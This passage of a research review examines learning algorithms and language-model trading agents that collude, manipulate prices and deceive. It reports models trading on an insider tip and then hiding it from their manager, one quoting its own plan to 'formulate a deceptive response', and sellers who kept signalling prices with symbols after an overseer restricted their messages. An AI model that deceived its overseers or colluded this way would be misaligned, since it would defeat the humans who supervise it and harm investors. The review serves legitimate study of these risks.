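All these market makers, like the informed traders discussed earlier, earn more by competing less. Programs that plan ahead can also learn to raise their profits by trading too aggressively. Goldstein calls basic Q-learning "reactive" because it adjusts only to past results. A program that plans ahead also anticipates how a trade now will change its opportunities later.

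*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) simulates a market in which a few planning programs trade as informed speculators. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but constraints on their trading keep them from eliminating it. When feedback trading is strong, the programs learn to buy at the same time and push the price above the asset's value. The feedback investors then buy and push it higher, and the programs sell together. The same scheme works in reverse, with the price falling too far and then recovering.

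Suppose an asset is worth 100, and each unit bought or sold moves its price by 1. Two speculators buy one unit each and pay 102 each. Feedback investors respond by buying 1.5 units for every dollar of the rise, or 3 units, which raises the price to 105, and then run out of money. If the speculators now sell together, they receive 103 each, a profit of 1 each. The feedback investors hold 3 units that cost them 105 each, and the price returns to 100 when they sell.

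If the feedback investors buy k units for every dollar of the rise, a speculator's profit is:

alone: k − 1

together: 2 × (k − 1)

With k at 1.5, a speculator who tried this scheme alone would make only 0.50. If k is below 1, the scheme loses money no matter how many speculators join. This is consistent with the finding that the programs create bubbles when feedback trading is strong.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than wide spreads. Once the price has reached 105, each speculator has an incentive to sell first. The first to sell would receive 104, a profit of 2. If that sale prompted the feedback investors to sell their 3 units, the partner would have to sell at 100 and would lose 2. A speculator who never joins in the buying is also difficult to punish, because the others have no large bubble to exploit. According to Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the programs overcome both obstacles without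 communicating. They use "compounded price-trigger rules", a more complex version of the price triggers that the earlier informed traders learned.

Goldstein illustrates the result with a price path that begins with a rise in the asset's value. The planning programs push the price above the new value, then unwind their positions until the price returns to it. Reactive programs do not trade this way in the same market. The comparison is only between programs that plan and programs that don't, so it does not show how many steps ahead a program has to look. Goldstein gives no profit figures for the planning programs and describes the work as in progress.

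A single program can learn to inflate a price without a planning module, as Mizuta's genetic algorithm did. But that algorithm chose a whole day's trades at once and had no partner program that might sell first. Planning seems to let several programs keep to such a scheme.

### How close this comes to a "pump and dump"

In a typical pump and dump, a promoter buys an obscure share, spreads false claims about the company, and sells to the people who believe them. Investors who buy near the top of the bubble created by the planning programs end up in much the same position.

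The most obvious missing element is a lie, since the programs publish nothing and their orders lead to real trades. The speculators also have no agreement with each other, and nobody needs to have wanted to draw other investors in. If the price rise begins with good news, the first purchases are ordinary informed trading, and it is hard to say at which purchase the manipulation begins.

Manipulation by trading alone may be a better comparison. US law also forbids a series of trades that raises a share's price for the purpose of inducing others to buy. The offence requires that purpose but no false statement. A planning program comes closer to having such a purpose than the fund's program with its eighteen numbers, because it chooses a purchase partly by predicting how the price will move afterwards. However, it may predict a further rise without modelling the investors who cause it, let alone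 intending to mislead them.

### Coordinated attacks on a currency

Programs can coordinate much more easily when none of them gains by acting differently from the others. *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) studies speculators who decide whether to attack a currency, for example by selling it while a government is trying to hold its exchange rate fixed. The sellers profit if enough of them sell to make the government give up, and lose money otherwise. Each speculator therefore wants to attack if the others will.

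Yang found that Q-learning programs can settle on attacking even when they have no information about the state of the economy. People seem to find this harder. Yang cites an experiment by Kim and Palfrey in which participants coordinated on the crisis only 12 per cent of the time, although they all knew what a successful attack would pay.

How the programs begin training may explain part of the difference. Suppose an attack by two speculators earns each of them 2, while a speculator who attacks alone loses 1. Early in training, each program chooses at random and so attacks about half the time. Attacking then earns 0.50 on average and staying out earns nothing, so both programs drift towards attacking without having to infer the other's reasoning. If a successful attack earned only 0.50, attacking would lose 0.25 on average, and both would learn to stay out.

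This coordination is not always profitable. When each program received a very accurate private signal about the economy, the programs sometimes attacked so readily that they lost money on average. With poor information, they were more cautious than theory predicts but still attacked more often than people do. They could also use irrelevant news to coordinate. Selling a currency one expects to fall is normally lawful, so Yang's result is a warning about financial stability rather than manipulation.

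### What several learners have done

Only the spoofing market makers and the planning speculators produced something that resembles an offence by traders. Both results depend on other participants responding predictably to orders or price movements, and the researchers built those responses into the market. High prices and small orders can arise without anyone to mislead, if rivals learn in ways that keep them from competing fully.

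| Study | Role | Algorithm | Learners | Outcome | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | Informed traders | Q-learning | Usually two, up to nine | Small orders, higher profits | Weak competition |
| Colliard and colleagues | Market makers | Q-learning without memory | Two or more | Average price of 4.97 instead of 2.8 | Weak competition |
| Cartea, Chang and Penalva | Market makers | Several learning algorithms | Two in the theorem | Profits that depend on the price step | Weak competition |
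| Cartea and colleagues | Market makers | Reinforcement learning | Two | One or both keep spoofing | Spoofing |
| Dou, Goldstein and Ji | Informed speculators | Q-learning with planning | A small number | Bubble, then joint selling | Manipulation by trading |
| Yang | Currency speculators | Q-learning | Several | Joint attacks | Neither; a risk to stability |
| *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* | Traders completing large orders | Deep reinforcement learning | Several | Collusive behaviour | Weak competition |

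## Trading agents built on language models

The speculators that inflated a price together could only trade, so they told nobody anything false. A program built on a language model can also write. Developers train such a model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and then train it further to give answers that people approve of. The program therefore starts with much of what people have written about markets, including that insider trading is illegal, whereas a Q-learning program starts with arbitrary numbers and has to learn even that large orders move prices.

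Users give a language model instructions in words instead of a reward function. They can easily include "obey the law", which is very hard to turn into a formula. The model may also write out its reasons before it acts, which creates a kind of evidence that a Q-table does not provide.

### A trader that writes posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) combined a reinforcement-learning trader with a small language model. The trader was trained with a refinement of the Michigan group's method. About every 30 seconds, it chooses how many shares to buy or sell and a tone between −1 (extremely negative) and 1 (extremely positive). Its holdings are limited to 1,000 shares, long or short. The language model then writes a social-media post about the share in the chosen tone. The prompt contains recent orders, an instruction to be an opinionated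 stock analyst, and a statement of how the analyst feels about the stock.

The trader's reward is the percentage change in its wealth since its last action, with nothing added for posting or being read. The simulated market replays recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. One other program trades there. About once a minute it samples recent posts, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd generated most of these posts beforehand from the recorded orders. The program does not discount posts from someone with a stake in the price.

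Training could lead the trader to match its tone to its position. Suppose the trader owns 1,000 shares and happens to choose a positive tone. If the reader then buys and lifts the price by two cents, the trader's wealth rises by $20, and training makes a positive tone more likely the next time it owns shares. When it owes shares, a fall in price would raise its wealth, so training would favor a negative tone.

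The trader earned an average of about $533 per session across the nine securities when it could not post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50 per cent. Its average profit rose for seven of the nine. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use the tone of its posts to steer the reader's trades.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Byrd infers the steering from the profits and does not report how tone varied with the trader's holdings. The profits are also very noisy. On AMD shares, the trader averaged $837 alone, $437 when the reader joined the market without seeing any posts, and $1,200 with posts. The reader lost only about $2.50 more per session when the trader could post, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from the recorded orders, which cannot respond to a post. The reader's trades might have changed the prices those orders were filled at, but so might the trader's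 own orders. Byrd also tested the pair only on the same hours used for training. A comparison with randomly chosen tones would show whether the choice of tone earned the extra money.

Suppose the trader did learn to mislead its readers. Nobody told it to, and Byrd points out that it "did not know what its actions meant". The trader had to discover when to sound cheerful and when to sound gloomy, but Byrd supplied the means of deception: control over tone, which could affect the reward only by changing what readers did; an audience that trades on mood; and a prompt that presents the chosen tone as a sincere opinion. The large order in the market-making model of Cartea and colleagues was similar, since its only added use was to tilt the order book.

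A firm could supply the same means for a better reason, such as a broker wanting one system that trades and also writes market commentary for clients. The broker might score the system on total profit without considering how the two jobs interact. It would then be hard to trace a false post to either part of the system. In Byrd's version, the trading agent picks the tone but cannot read the post, and the language model writes the post without access to the agent's holdings. One post falsely described 10,000 shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes".

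### Insider trading under pressure

Unlike the language model in Byrd's experiment, which only wrote text, OpenAI's GPT-4 made trading decisions in a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. It traded for a simulated firm that needed better results. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, recounts that the model received an insider's tip, traded on it, and then avoided mentioning the tip in its report to a fictional manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie. How often it traded on such tips depended heavily on whether its instructions stressed profit or discouraged such trades.

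In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven models that anyone can download, released in 2024 or early 2025. The public recommendation was to hold the shares, but the program also received private information that a merger was imminent. The researchers compared a single program with a team of three, in which one gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one made the decision. They varied the instructions and the kind of pressure, ran each combination 100 times, and had another language model judge the results.

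| | One program | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked directly, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |

Teams differed from single programs mainly in making the trade more often. Once they had made it, they were hardly more likely to conceal it. The division of labour may explain part of the difference in how often they traded. The first member's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the tip may have looked like ordinary research by the time it reached the member who decided.

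Telling the programs to behave ethically helped teams much less than single programs. When the scenario threatened the organisation's survival, teams with ethical instructions still traded and kept up the deception in 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 9 per cent for single programs. Onyame and colleagues found it more effective to train the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading. After this training, single programs traded on the tip in 24 per cent of runs and teams in 37 per cent.

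These rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed program would do the same. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) gave 149 insider-trading prompts to a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused most of them. The scenarios also gave the program a direct incentive to trade unlawfully, much as the Michigan experiment did by including outside holdings in the reward. Still, unlawful-looking trades can occur without a tip or a threat. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 an ordinary market-making task with no order checks, and it traded with its own waiting orders in 10 of 30 sessions.

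### Prices above the competitive level

Hao Yang doubted that anyone would train the Q-learning traders for so many periods, but language models don't need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 programs set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods, in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. The researchers told each program to maximise long-run profit. They did not describe customer demand or reveal that the competitor was also a program, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

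Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and with the version that stressed profit, the firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's. When asked, the programs given that version also answered that undercutting sells more, so the sentence about undercutting in the other version changed the emphasis rather than the information. A designer could therefore raise or lower prices considerably by editing a sentence that seems to have nothing to do with collusion. The high prices also appeared with the much newer GPT-5.2.

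Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar market. Their score works like the collusion index of Dou and colleagues, with 0 for competitive profits and 1 for a monopolist's. Results for six of the models were:

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
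| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The scores are imprecise because each three-firm average comes from only six runs. A score far below zero probably reflects poor pricing more than healthy competition, since a firm that understood the market would not give up so much profit.

Other studies let the programs choose quantities instead of prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms produced too little overall, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. The firms in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) sold several products and divided the market between themselves.

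The closest of these experiments to a securities market is an auction with five buyers and five sellers, reported in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Each seller could supply a unit of metal at a cost of $80, and each buyer valued one at $100. Buyers could enter bids and sellers could enter offers in each of 30 rounds. In most versions the sellers could also message each other. The researchers sometimes added an overseer who read the messages, or a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep up their profit margins.

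| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

With five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, so a price of $96 is not in itself a sign of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. The threat also gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did, because the note said management was tracking the average price of its trades. Sellers who exchanged messages earned less than those who could not, because higher offers led to fewer trades.

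The messages are better evidence of coordination than the prices. Sellers openly discussed what to charge. When the overseer caught them and limited messages to five characters, some kept sending symbols such as a downward arrow. Discussing prices with rivals is much closer to an ordinary unlawful agreement than the behavior of Q-learning programs that never communicate.

### Whether anyone punishes a cheat

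High prices alone do not show that the programs are enforcing them on each other. To test for enforcement, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one program in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference should come from the cheating.

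They applied the test to informed traders in a market like that of Dou and colleagues. None of the language models that traded without further training punished a cheat unless its instructions told it to, and none earned more than competing traders would. But some scored as a cartel on an index based on order size, because they did not adjust their orders to the amount of noise trading. Suppose competing traders in one market would order 0.71 units for every dollar of mispricing, and a cartel would order 0.53. With twice as much noise trading, these figures would double to about 1.4 and 1.1. A trader who always orders one unit per dollar would then order more than competing traders in the first market but less than a cartel in the second.

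Tran and Yu trained a small model by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, and it learned this habit. In the noisier market it earned about 15 per cent more than competing traders would, roughly what a cartel earns, but it placed the same orders when it had no rival.

The test also weakens the case that punishment sustains collusion among Q-learning traders. In a market with little noise, where Dou and colleagues had found price-trigger strategies, Tran and Yu's Q-learners reacted only weakly to cheating, and cheating was still profitable.

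Results for price-setters were more mixed. GPT-5.2 answered a 10 per cent price cut with a cut of about the same size, nearly three times the cut that would maximise a firm's current profit. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. None of the other language models punished price cuts unless they were told to or trained against a cheating rival. The test could miss a program that punishes only repeated cheating, and Tran and Yu did not try the strongest models from every developer. All these markets are simulated, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

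### Written reasons as evidence of intent

One of the models that Onyame and colleagues tested traded on the merger tip, then wrote in its private reasoning, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." It then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted a promising trend. If a human trader had written that sentence in a notebook, a prosecutor would need little else to prove concealment. Whether it is equally strong evidence when a program writes it depends on whether the program's written reasons cause its actions.

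The plan a language model writes sometimes affects the prices it sets. Fish and colleagues stopped their pricing experiment partway through, replaced a program's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the program continue. Its prices rose substantially. The plan therefore helped produce the price, but it was probably not the only cause, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. Wanting to avoid a price war is lawful, so proving that this wish raised the price does not prove an agreement.

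In other cases, what a model writes is a poor guide to what it does. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses to Tran and Yu's pricing task, and it did retaliate. Some of the open models wrote about them in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated. A court that relied on those models' notes would wrongly find a threat of retaliation.

Innocent-looking reasons are not much reassurance either. Lee and Park compared what each model wrote about the causes of its prices with the actual pricing patterns. GPT-5's account was the most accurate, yet the model kept prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote openly of aiming to cooperate and priced accordingly, but its account of what drove its prices was less accurate than most. A regulator reading these accounts would have discovered Sonnet's cooperation but had less reason to look closely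 at GPT-5.

The explanations a program gives after the event deserve the least trust. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have chosen differently from one run to the next. Yet when asked later, the models named options across the whole list, and once an answer was in the conversation, they produced reasons that fitted it. An investigator who asks a trading program why it bought a share may get a fluent answer that had no part in the purchase.

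Changing the situation is a better test than reading the model's stated reasons. Shkolnikov rebuilt the insider-trading scenario with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. This is evidence against assuming that such programs have no representation of what other people believe, as one could safely assume of a program that was only a table of eighteen numbers. However, the effect fell to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

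Shkolnikov argues that even this does not show that the model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the role, the goal and often the strategy come from the prompt or the training data. Explicitly instructing the models to conceal the tip raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen beyond the effect of a motive alone. Shkolnikov's argument is a reasonable objection to calling the model an independent schemer. It is less persuasive as a test of intent, since a human trader whose employer supplied both the motive and the method could still intend to deceive.

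The written reasons may matter more as evidence about the people around the program. If a plan to conceal a trade exists only in a neural network's weights, the designer can say that nobody could have read it, but that excuse is much weaker if the program wrote the plan in plain English and the firm kept the file.

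## What has been seen in real markets

As of early December 2026, no regulator, court or study has publicly documented a learning algorithm that manipulated a real market without anyone intending it. The closest documented behaviour is accidental trading between one firm's own programs, which is common. There is also good evidence that rivals can keep prices high without an obvious agreement, but it comes from human share dealers and German petrol stations.

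### What an empty record is worth

Regulators have punished firms over trading algorithms, but in the known cases people had chosen the strategy. In 2014 the SEC imposed a $1 million penalty on Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, for manipulating share prices on Nasdaq. *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* explains that the firm had designed its algorithm around a legal strategy of exploiting imbalances between buy and sell orders. Athena traded heavily in the last seconds before the close, much like the fund's program in the opening example, but Athena's staff wrote the rules. The SEC's 2025 settlement with the hedge fund Two Sigma likewise concerned what an employee had done to the firm's models, not anything the models had learned.

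Two surveys of the risks from early 2026 report no real case, though both would have been natural places to mention one. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, explains how a self-learning algorithm might discover spoofing. But its example of a program exploiting its reward comes from a boat-racing game, in which the program drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of heading for the finish line. *AI in Trading* (2026), by FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets, calls unintended spoofing "conceptually possible". These omissions don't prove that there have been no cases, because a regulator may not discuss an open investigation and FMSB's members have little reason to publicise their own mishaps.

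Official reassurance about AI in markets usually doesn't address whether algorithms learn to make unlawful-looking trades. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI at present, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. A program could nudge one share's closing price for years without threatening the financial system.

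An unintended case could also easily leave no public trace. If a firm's own surveillance catches the program, the firm can switch it off. If a regulator notices first, it may struggle to prove intent, and then drop the matter or settle with the firm over poor supervision. In either case, the public may never find out that the program had learned the trade by itself.

Suppose that each case of an algorithm learning to manipulate a market has a one in ten chance of becoming public. If there had been five cases, the chance that none became public would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. With fifty cases, it would be about half of 1 per cent. On that assumption, the absence of public cases is decent evidence that such manipulation is not widespread, but almost no evidence that it has never happened.

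### When a firm trades with itself

Accidental self-trades look like wash trades to an outside observer, and algorithms that don't learn can also make them. The firm pays fees on both sides of the trade, and its holdings don't change.

A large firm will often trade with itself by chance. If its programs place a quarter of the waiting orders in a share and a quarter of the orders that trade against them, random matching would make 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25 per cent, of all trades in that share self-trades. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2014), FINRA had found several instances in which self-trades made up more than 5 per cent of a security's volume on a particular day.

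The best figures come from the market for US government debt on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the price of ten-year Treasury notes shot up and came back down for no obvious reason. US agencies later went through the trading records of each participant, and compared them with records from ordinary days. Self-trades made up these shares of trading in ten-year notes and in futures on them:

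| | Notes | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 15 October, whole day | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| While the price rose | 14.9% | 11.5% |
| While the price fell | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Nearly all of this came from proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money and often run several algorithms at once. One can check roughly how much of it chance would explain. Take two random trades by the most active of these firms in the notes, and the probability that both belong to the same firm was about 0.23. If the firms have the same share of waiting orders as of the orders that trade against them, then:

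expected self-trades = (firms' share of trading)² × 0.23

The firms usually did a little over half of the trading in notes, for which the formula gives about 6 per cent, close to the actual 5.6. While the price was rising, they did 73.5 per cent of it, for which the formula gives about 12 per cent, not far below the actual 14.9. While the price was falling, they did 62 per cent, for which the formula gives 9 per cent, but the actual figure was 1.2. Chance is therefore a good explanation of the ordinary level and of most of the jump, but not of the sudden drop.

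During the six minutes in which the price rose, the self-trades also added about $160 million to the excess of buying over selling in the notes, nearly a fifth of the total. To outside observers, demand would have looked about a quarter stronger than it was. Whether this helped push up the price is unknown. The agencies made no finding on whether any of the trades were unlawful, and their figures don't show whether any of the algorithms involved had learned its strategy.

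FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* requires firms to prevent patterns of self-trading by related algorithms. FINRA first drafted the rule for "wash sales", then changed the term to "self-trades" to cover unintended trades. It argued that such trades can still create a false impression of activity, and that firms would tolerate them rather than pay to prevent them. Isolated self-trades do not break the rule if the firm's procedures are reasonable.

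FINRA generally accepts self-trades between unrelated algorithms, but when it proposed the rule, it added that frequent ones might raise a presumption that the firm had intended them. A group of proprietary traders objected that it would be "inappropriate and inaccurate" to infer intent from volume alone. The arithmetic supports their objection, since a firm with a quarter of the trading would pass 5 per cent without anyone intending it. FINRA kept to its view that frequent self-trades may raise concerns about intent. It also refused to name a safe level, because firms could then trade with themselves freely up to it. The SEC approved the rule.

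Learning could make self-trades rarer or more common, depending on the reward. Two programs that are each scored on their own profit have no reason to avoid each other, because a trade between them counts the same as a trade with anyone else. If both are scored on the firm's total profit, they should learn to avoid self-trades, which cost fees and earn nothing. But in a market where the extra volume attracts other buyers, the same reward could teach them to seek out self-trades, to the extent that a program can act on purpose.

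### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

Coordination between rival firms is harder to find, because each firm's own records may look normal. Christie and Schultz found their evidence by comparing many dealers' quotes from 1991 for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of these shares, dealers almost never quoted a price with an odd eighth of a dollar, such as $10 3/8. Quotes for similar shares on the New York and American exchanges used the whole range of eighths. Avoiding odd eighths kept the spread at 25 cents or more, so an investor who bought and resold 1,000 shares paid at least $250 when she might have paid $125.

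When newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares, including Microsoft and Intel, began quoting odd eighths almost at once, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. The earlier pattern by itself had other possible explanations. For example, brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer who had promised to match the best quote, so a dealer who narrowed the spread might win little extra business. But this cannot easily explain the sudden change, because the dealers' costs and their arrangements with brokers had not changed overnight.

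The US Department of Justice then investigated and found recorded telephone calls in which dealers pressed one another not to narrow their quotes, so at least some of the coordination was explicit. The case shows why it is risky to infer intent from prices alone, since investigators needed the recordings to tell an agreement from a habit.

A similar study of learning market makers could show that their spreads were suspiciously wide or that they avoided certain prices, but not how the programs had come to behave that way. Publicity would be a much less informative test, because the programs would quote as before until somebody retrained them. Unchanged quotes after a scandal could come from programs that had learned to compete less, but also from honest dealers with high costs.

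### Petrol stations with pricing software

The best observational evidence on pricing programs comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how the stations' margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) changed.

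The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it by looking for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, change them by different amounts, and respond faster to a rival. A station might also have adopted the software because its market was already changing. To account for this, they used the decisions of each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions around a single station.

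In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but did not rise at those that had none. The most informative comparison was between areas with exactly two stations, where margins rose by 28 per cent if both stations adopted and did not change if only one did. The rise began only about a year after the second adoption.

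If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The delay also fits programs that slowly learn not to undercut each other, but it would equally fit managers who spent a year adjusting the settings. The researchers could not see inside the software to tell whether it learned by trial and error, and they did not know whether two rivals had bought it from the same supplier. The study is therefore strong evidence that competition weakened when both stations automated, but weaker evidence that the programs learned by themselves not to undercut each other.

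Coordination is probably harder in trading than in petrol retailing. Two stations on the same road see each other's prices all day and keep the same rival for years, while a market maker in a busy share faces many competitors, often without knowing who they are. Corporate bonds are a closer match to petrol, because a handful of dealers may quote to the same clients. The design of the petrol study would carry over well. A researcher could compare spreads in securities where one dealer had switched to a learning program with spreads in those where all the dealers had, but would need to know when each dealer switched.

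### How much live trading relies on learning

Few programs in live markets seem to have the freedom that the simulated learners had. When the AFM studied Dutch proprietary trading firms in 2023, it found several using machine learning on a large scale, mainly to predict prices from the order book. The algorithms could take only a limited range of actions, and the regulator did not come across any reinforcement learning. By April 2026 the AFM had described self-learning models that adjust how quickly and aggressively a broker carries out an order, but it said fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

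Nasdaq's order type shows that an exchange and its regulator will accept reinforcement learning in a live market, but it is a poor guide to the risk of manipulation. The program decides how many milliseconds certain orders must wait before they can trade. Investors still decide what to buy or sell, and the program cannot place or cancel orders of its own.

Survey figures on "AI" cover much more than self-learning trading algorithms. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) draws on answers from 323 institutions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Use of AI by asset managers* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of them used AI or intended to within a year, with larger fund managers and proprietary traders leading. But the survey also covered depositaries and trading platforms, and a firm that summarises research with a chatbot counts as a user.

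Accounts of trading in particular describe narrower uses. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that trading firms use systems with greater autonomy mainly for research, coding and surveillance, not for fully autonomous trading. FMSB, after talking to its member firms, reports that AI most often supplies forecasts and other inputs to a larger system that people supervise. Its illustrative cases go further. In one, two firms make markets in corporate bonds with reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning from their own live trades, but FMSB does not say that any firm does this. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that human traders think agentic traders are still far off, partly because they worry about rogue agents.

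All these accounts depend on what firms and their staff are willing to disclose. A learning strategy that makes money is a trade secret, and traders have an interest in believing that programs will not replace them soon. Still, the regulators and the industry agree fairly closely.

Full autonomy is in any case more than manipulation requires. What matters is whether the program's own decisions include the steps of the trade:

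| Use of learning | What the program decides | What it could learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Price forecasts | A number that another program uses | Nothing directly |
| Nasdaq's order type | How long an order waits | Nothing directly |
| Carrying out a large order | Size, timing and price of each part | Move prices; spoof, if it can cancel orders |
| Market making | Bids, offers and cancellations | Spoof; keep spreads wide |

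A supervised program in either of the last two rows can take every action that Byrd's learner needed. Its supervisor may see only that it is profitable and within its limits. The standard controls that FMSB lists cap price, order size and total position, and they work well against a program that trades out of control. They would not stop a spoofer who bids for 5,000 shares under a cap of 10,000. FMSB recognises this and recommends separate controls that look for forbidden patterns, which again raises the problem of telling a spoofer from an honest market maker.

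### From the simulator to the market

Since nobody has documented a real case, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Their most serious limit is that researchers choose how prices respond to orders. For example, the spoofer in the small order book gains $10 if her large bid moves the price as she intends and loses $100 if somebody fills it. With a 5 per cent chance of being filled, she makes $4.50 on average per attempt. If real traders respond only a quarter as strongly as the simulated ones, her gain falls to $2.50 and she loses about $2.60 on average per attempt. A simulator that overstates how strongly traders respond can therefore lead a program to learn a strategy that would lose money in a real market.

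The simulated markets also contain few kinds of trader, and most of them never notice the manipulation. Real markets have traders who would gladly exploit a predictable manipulator, and exchanges that watch for manipulation. Manipulation therefore probably lasts longer in a simulator than it would in a heavily traded share. The difference is likely smaller for thinly traded assets, where there may be hardly anyone to notice.

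A program that learns only from live trading would also get far less practice at moving a benchmark than at spoofing. It would see one closing price a day. If it tried a random order at one close in a hundred, it would test the fund's trade two or three times a year, and the market would have changed long before it learned anything. For spoofing, a program that acts every five seconds makes about 4,700 decisions in a trading day of six and a half hours, so the same rate of experimentation would give it 47 random tries a day. A program could therefore plausibly learn to spoof from live trading, though slowly, but it is very unlikely to learn to move a benchmark that way.

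Dou and colleagues point out that firms can avoid the wait by training programs in simulators before deploying them. But a firm's simulator also relies on assumptions about how other traders behave, so the other limits remain.

A program that has learned to spoof in an unrealistic simulator will still spoof on its first day in the real market, whether or not spoofing works there. Under the CFTC's definition, a spoof order can be forbidden even if it achieves nothing, as long as there was intent to cancel it. If a firm later keeps only the programs that earn money, it may unknowingly select the ones whose manipulation works.

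The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which will let central banks watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project should show how such agents react to one another, but its designers will again choose how prices respond to trades.

### Records that would settle the question

To see whether a program began to place and cancel large orders after a particular retraining, an investigator would have to combine order records with records of when the program was retrained. Regulators and exchanges have the order records. In the United States, an audit trail lets regulators follow each order in a share from entry to cancellation and link it to a customer, and European rules require firms to record which algorithm was behind an order. Such analysis is feasible, since US agencies studying the events of 15 October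 2014 managed to separate the trades of individual algorithms during those twelve minutes.

The firms have everything else, including the reward function, the simulator and the successive versions of the program. The AFM wants them to keep, at a minimum, a record of each version, its retraining, changes to its objective and any human interventions. European firms must also assess their trading algorithms every year, and the AFM announced that it would request the resulting validation reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, with AI as one focus. These reports may still leave out the training runs, where a learned manipulation would first appear.

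A firm with those records could run a fairly decisive test. It could retrain the program in the same simulator, but with other traders unable to react to its orders, much as Mizuta did by fixing prices in advance. If the large cancelled orders disappeared, the program had probably been placing them for their effect on other traders. But a bad result would be evidence against the firm, so the firm is unlikely to publish it and may prefer not to run the test.

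No single firm could run the equivalent test for coordination, because it has only its own program. A regulator could collect the finished programs of several market makers and check whether any of them would earn more by quoting narrower spreads against the others. Current supervision instead focuses on exposures and communication, which regulators now use AI to monitor, as Davis (2026) reported on 4 December in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*. Monitoring communication might have caught the Nasdaq dealers on the telephone, but there are no messages to intercept between two programs that have each learned to keep their spreads wide.

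## Whether the law reaches a trade that nobody intended

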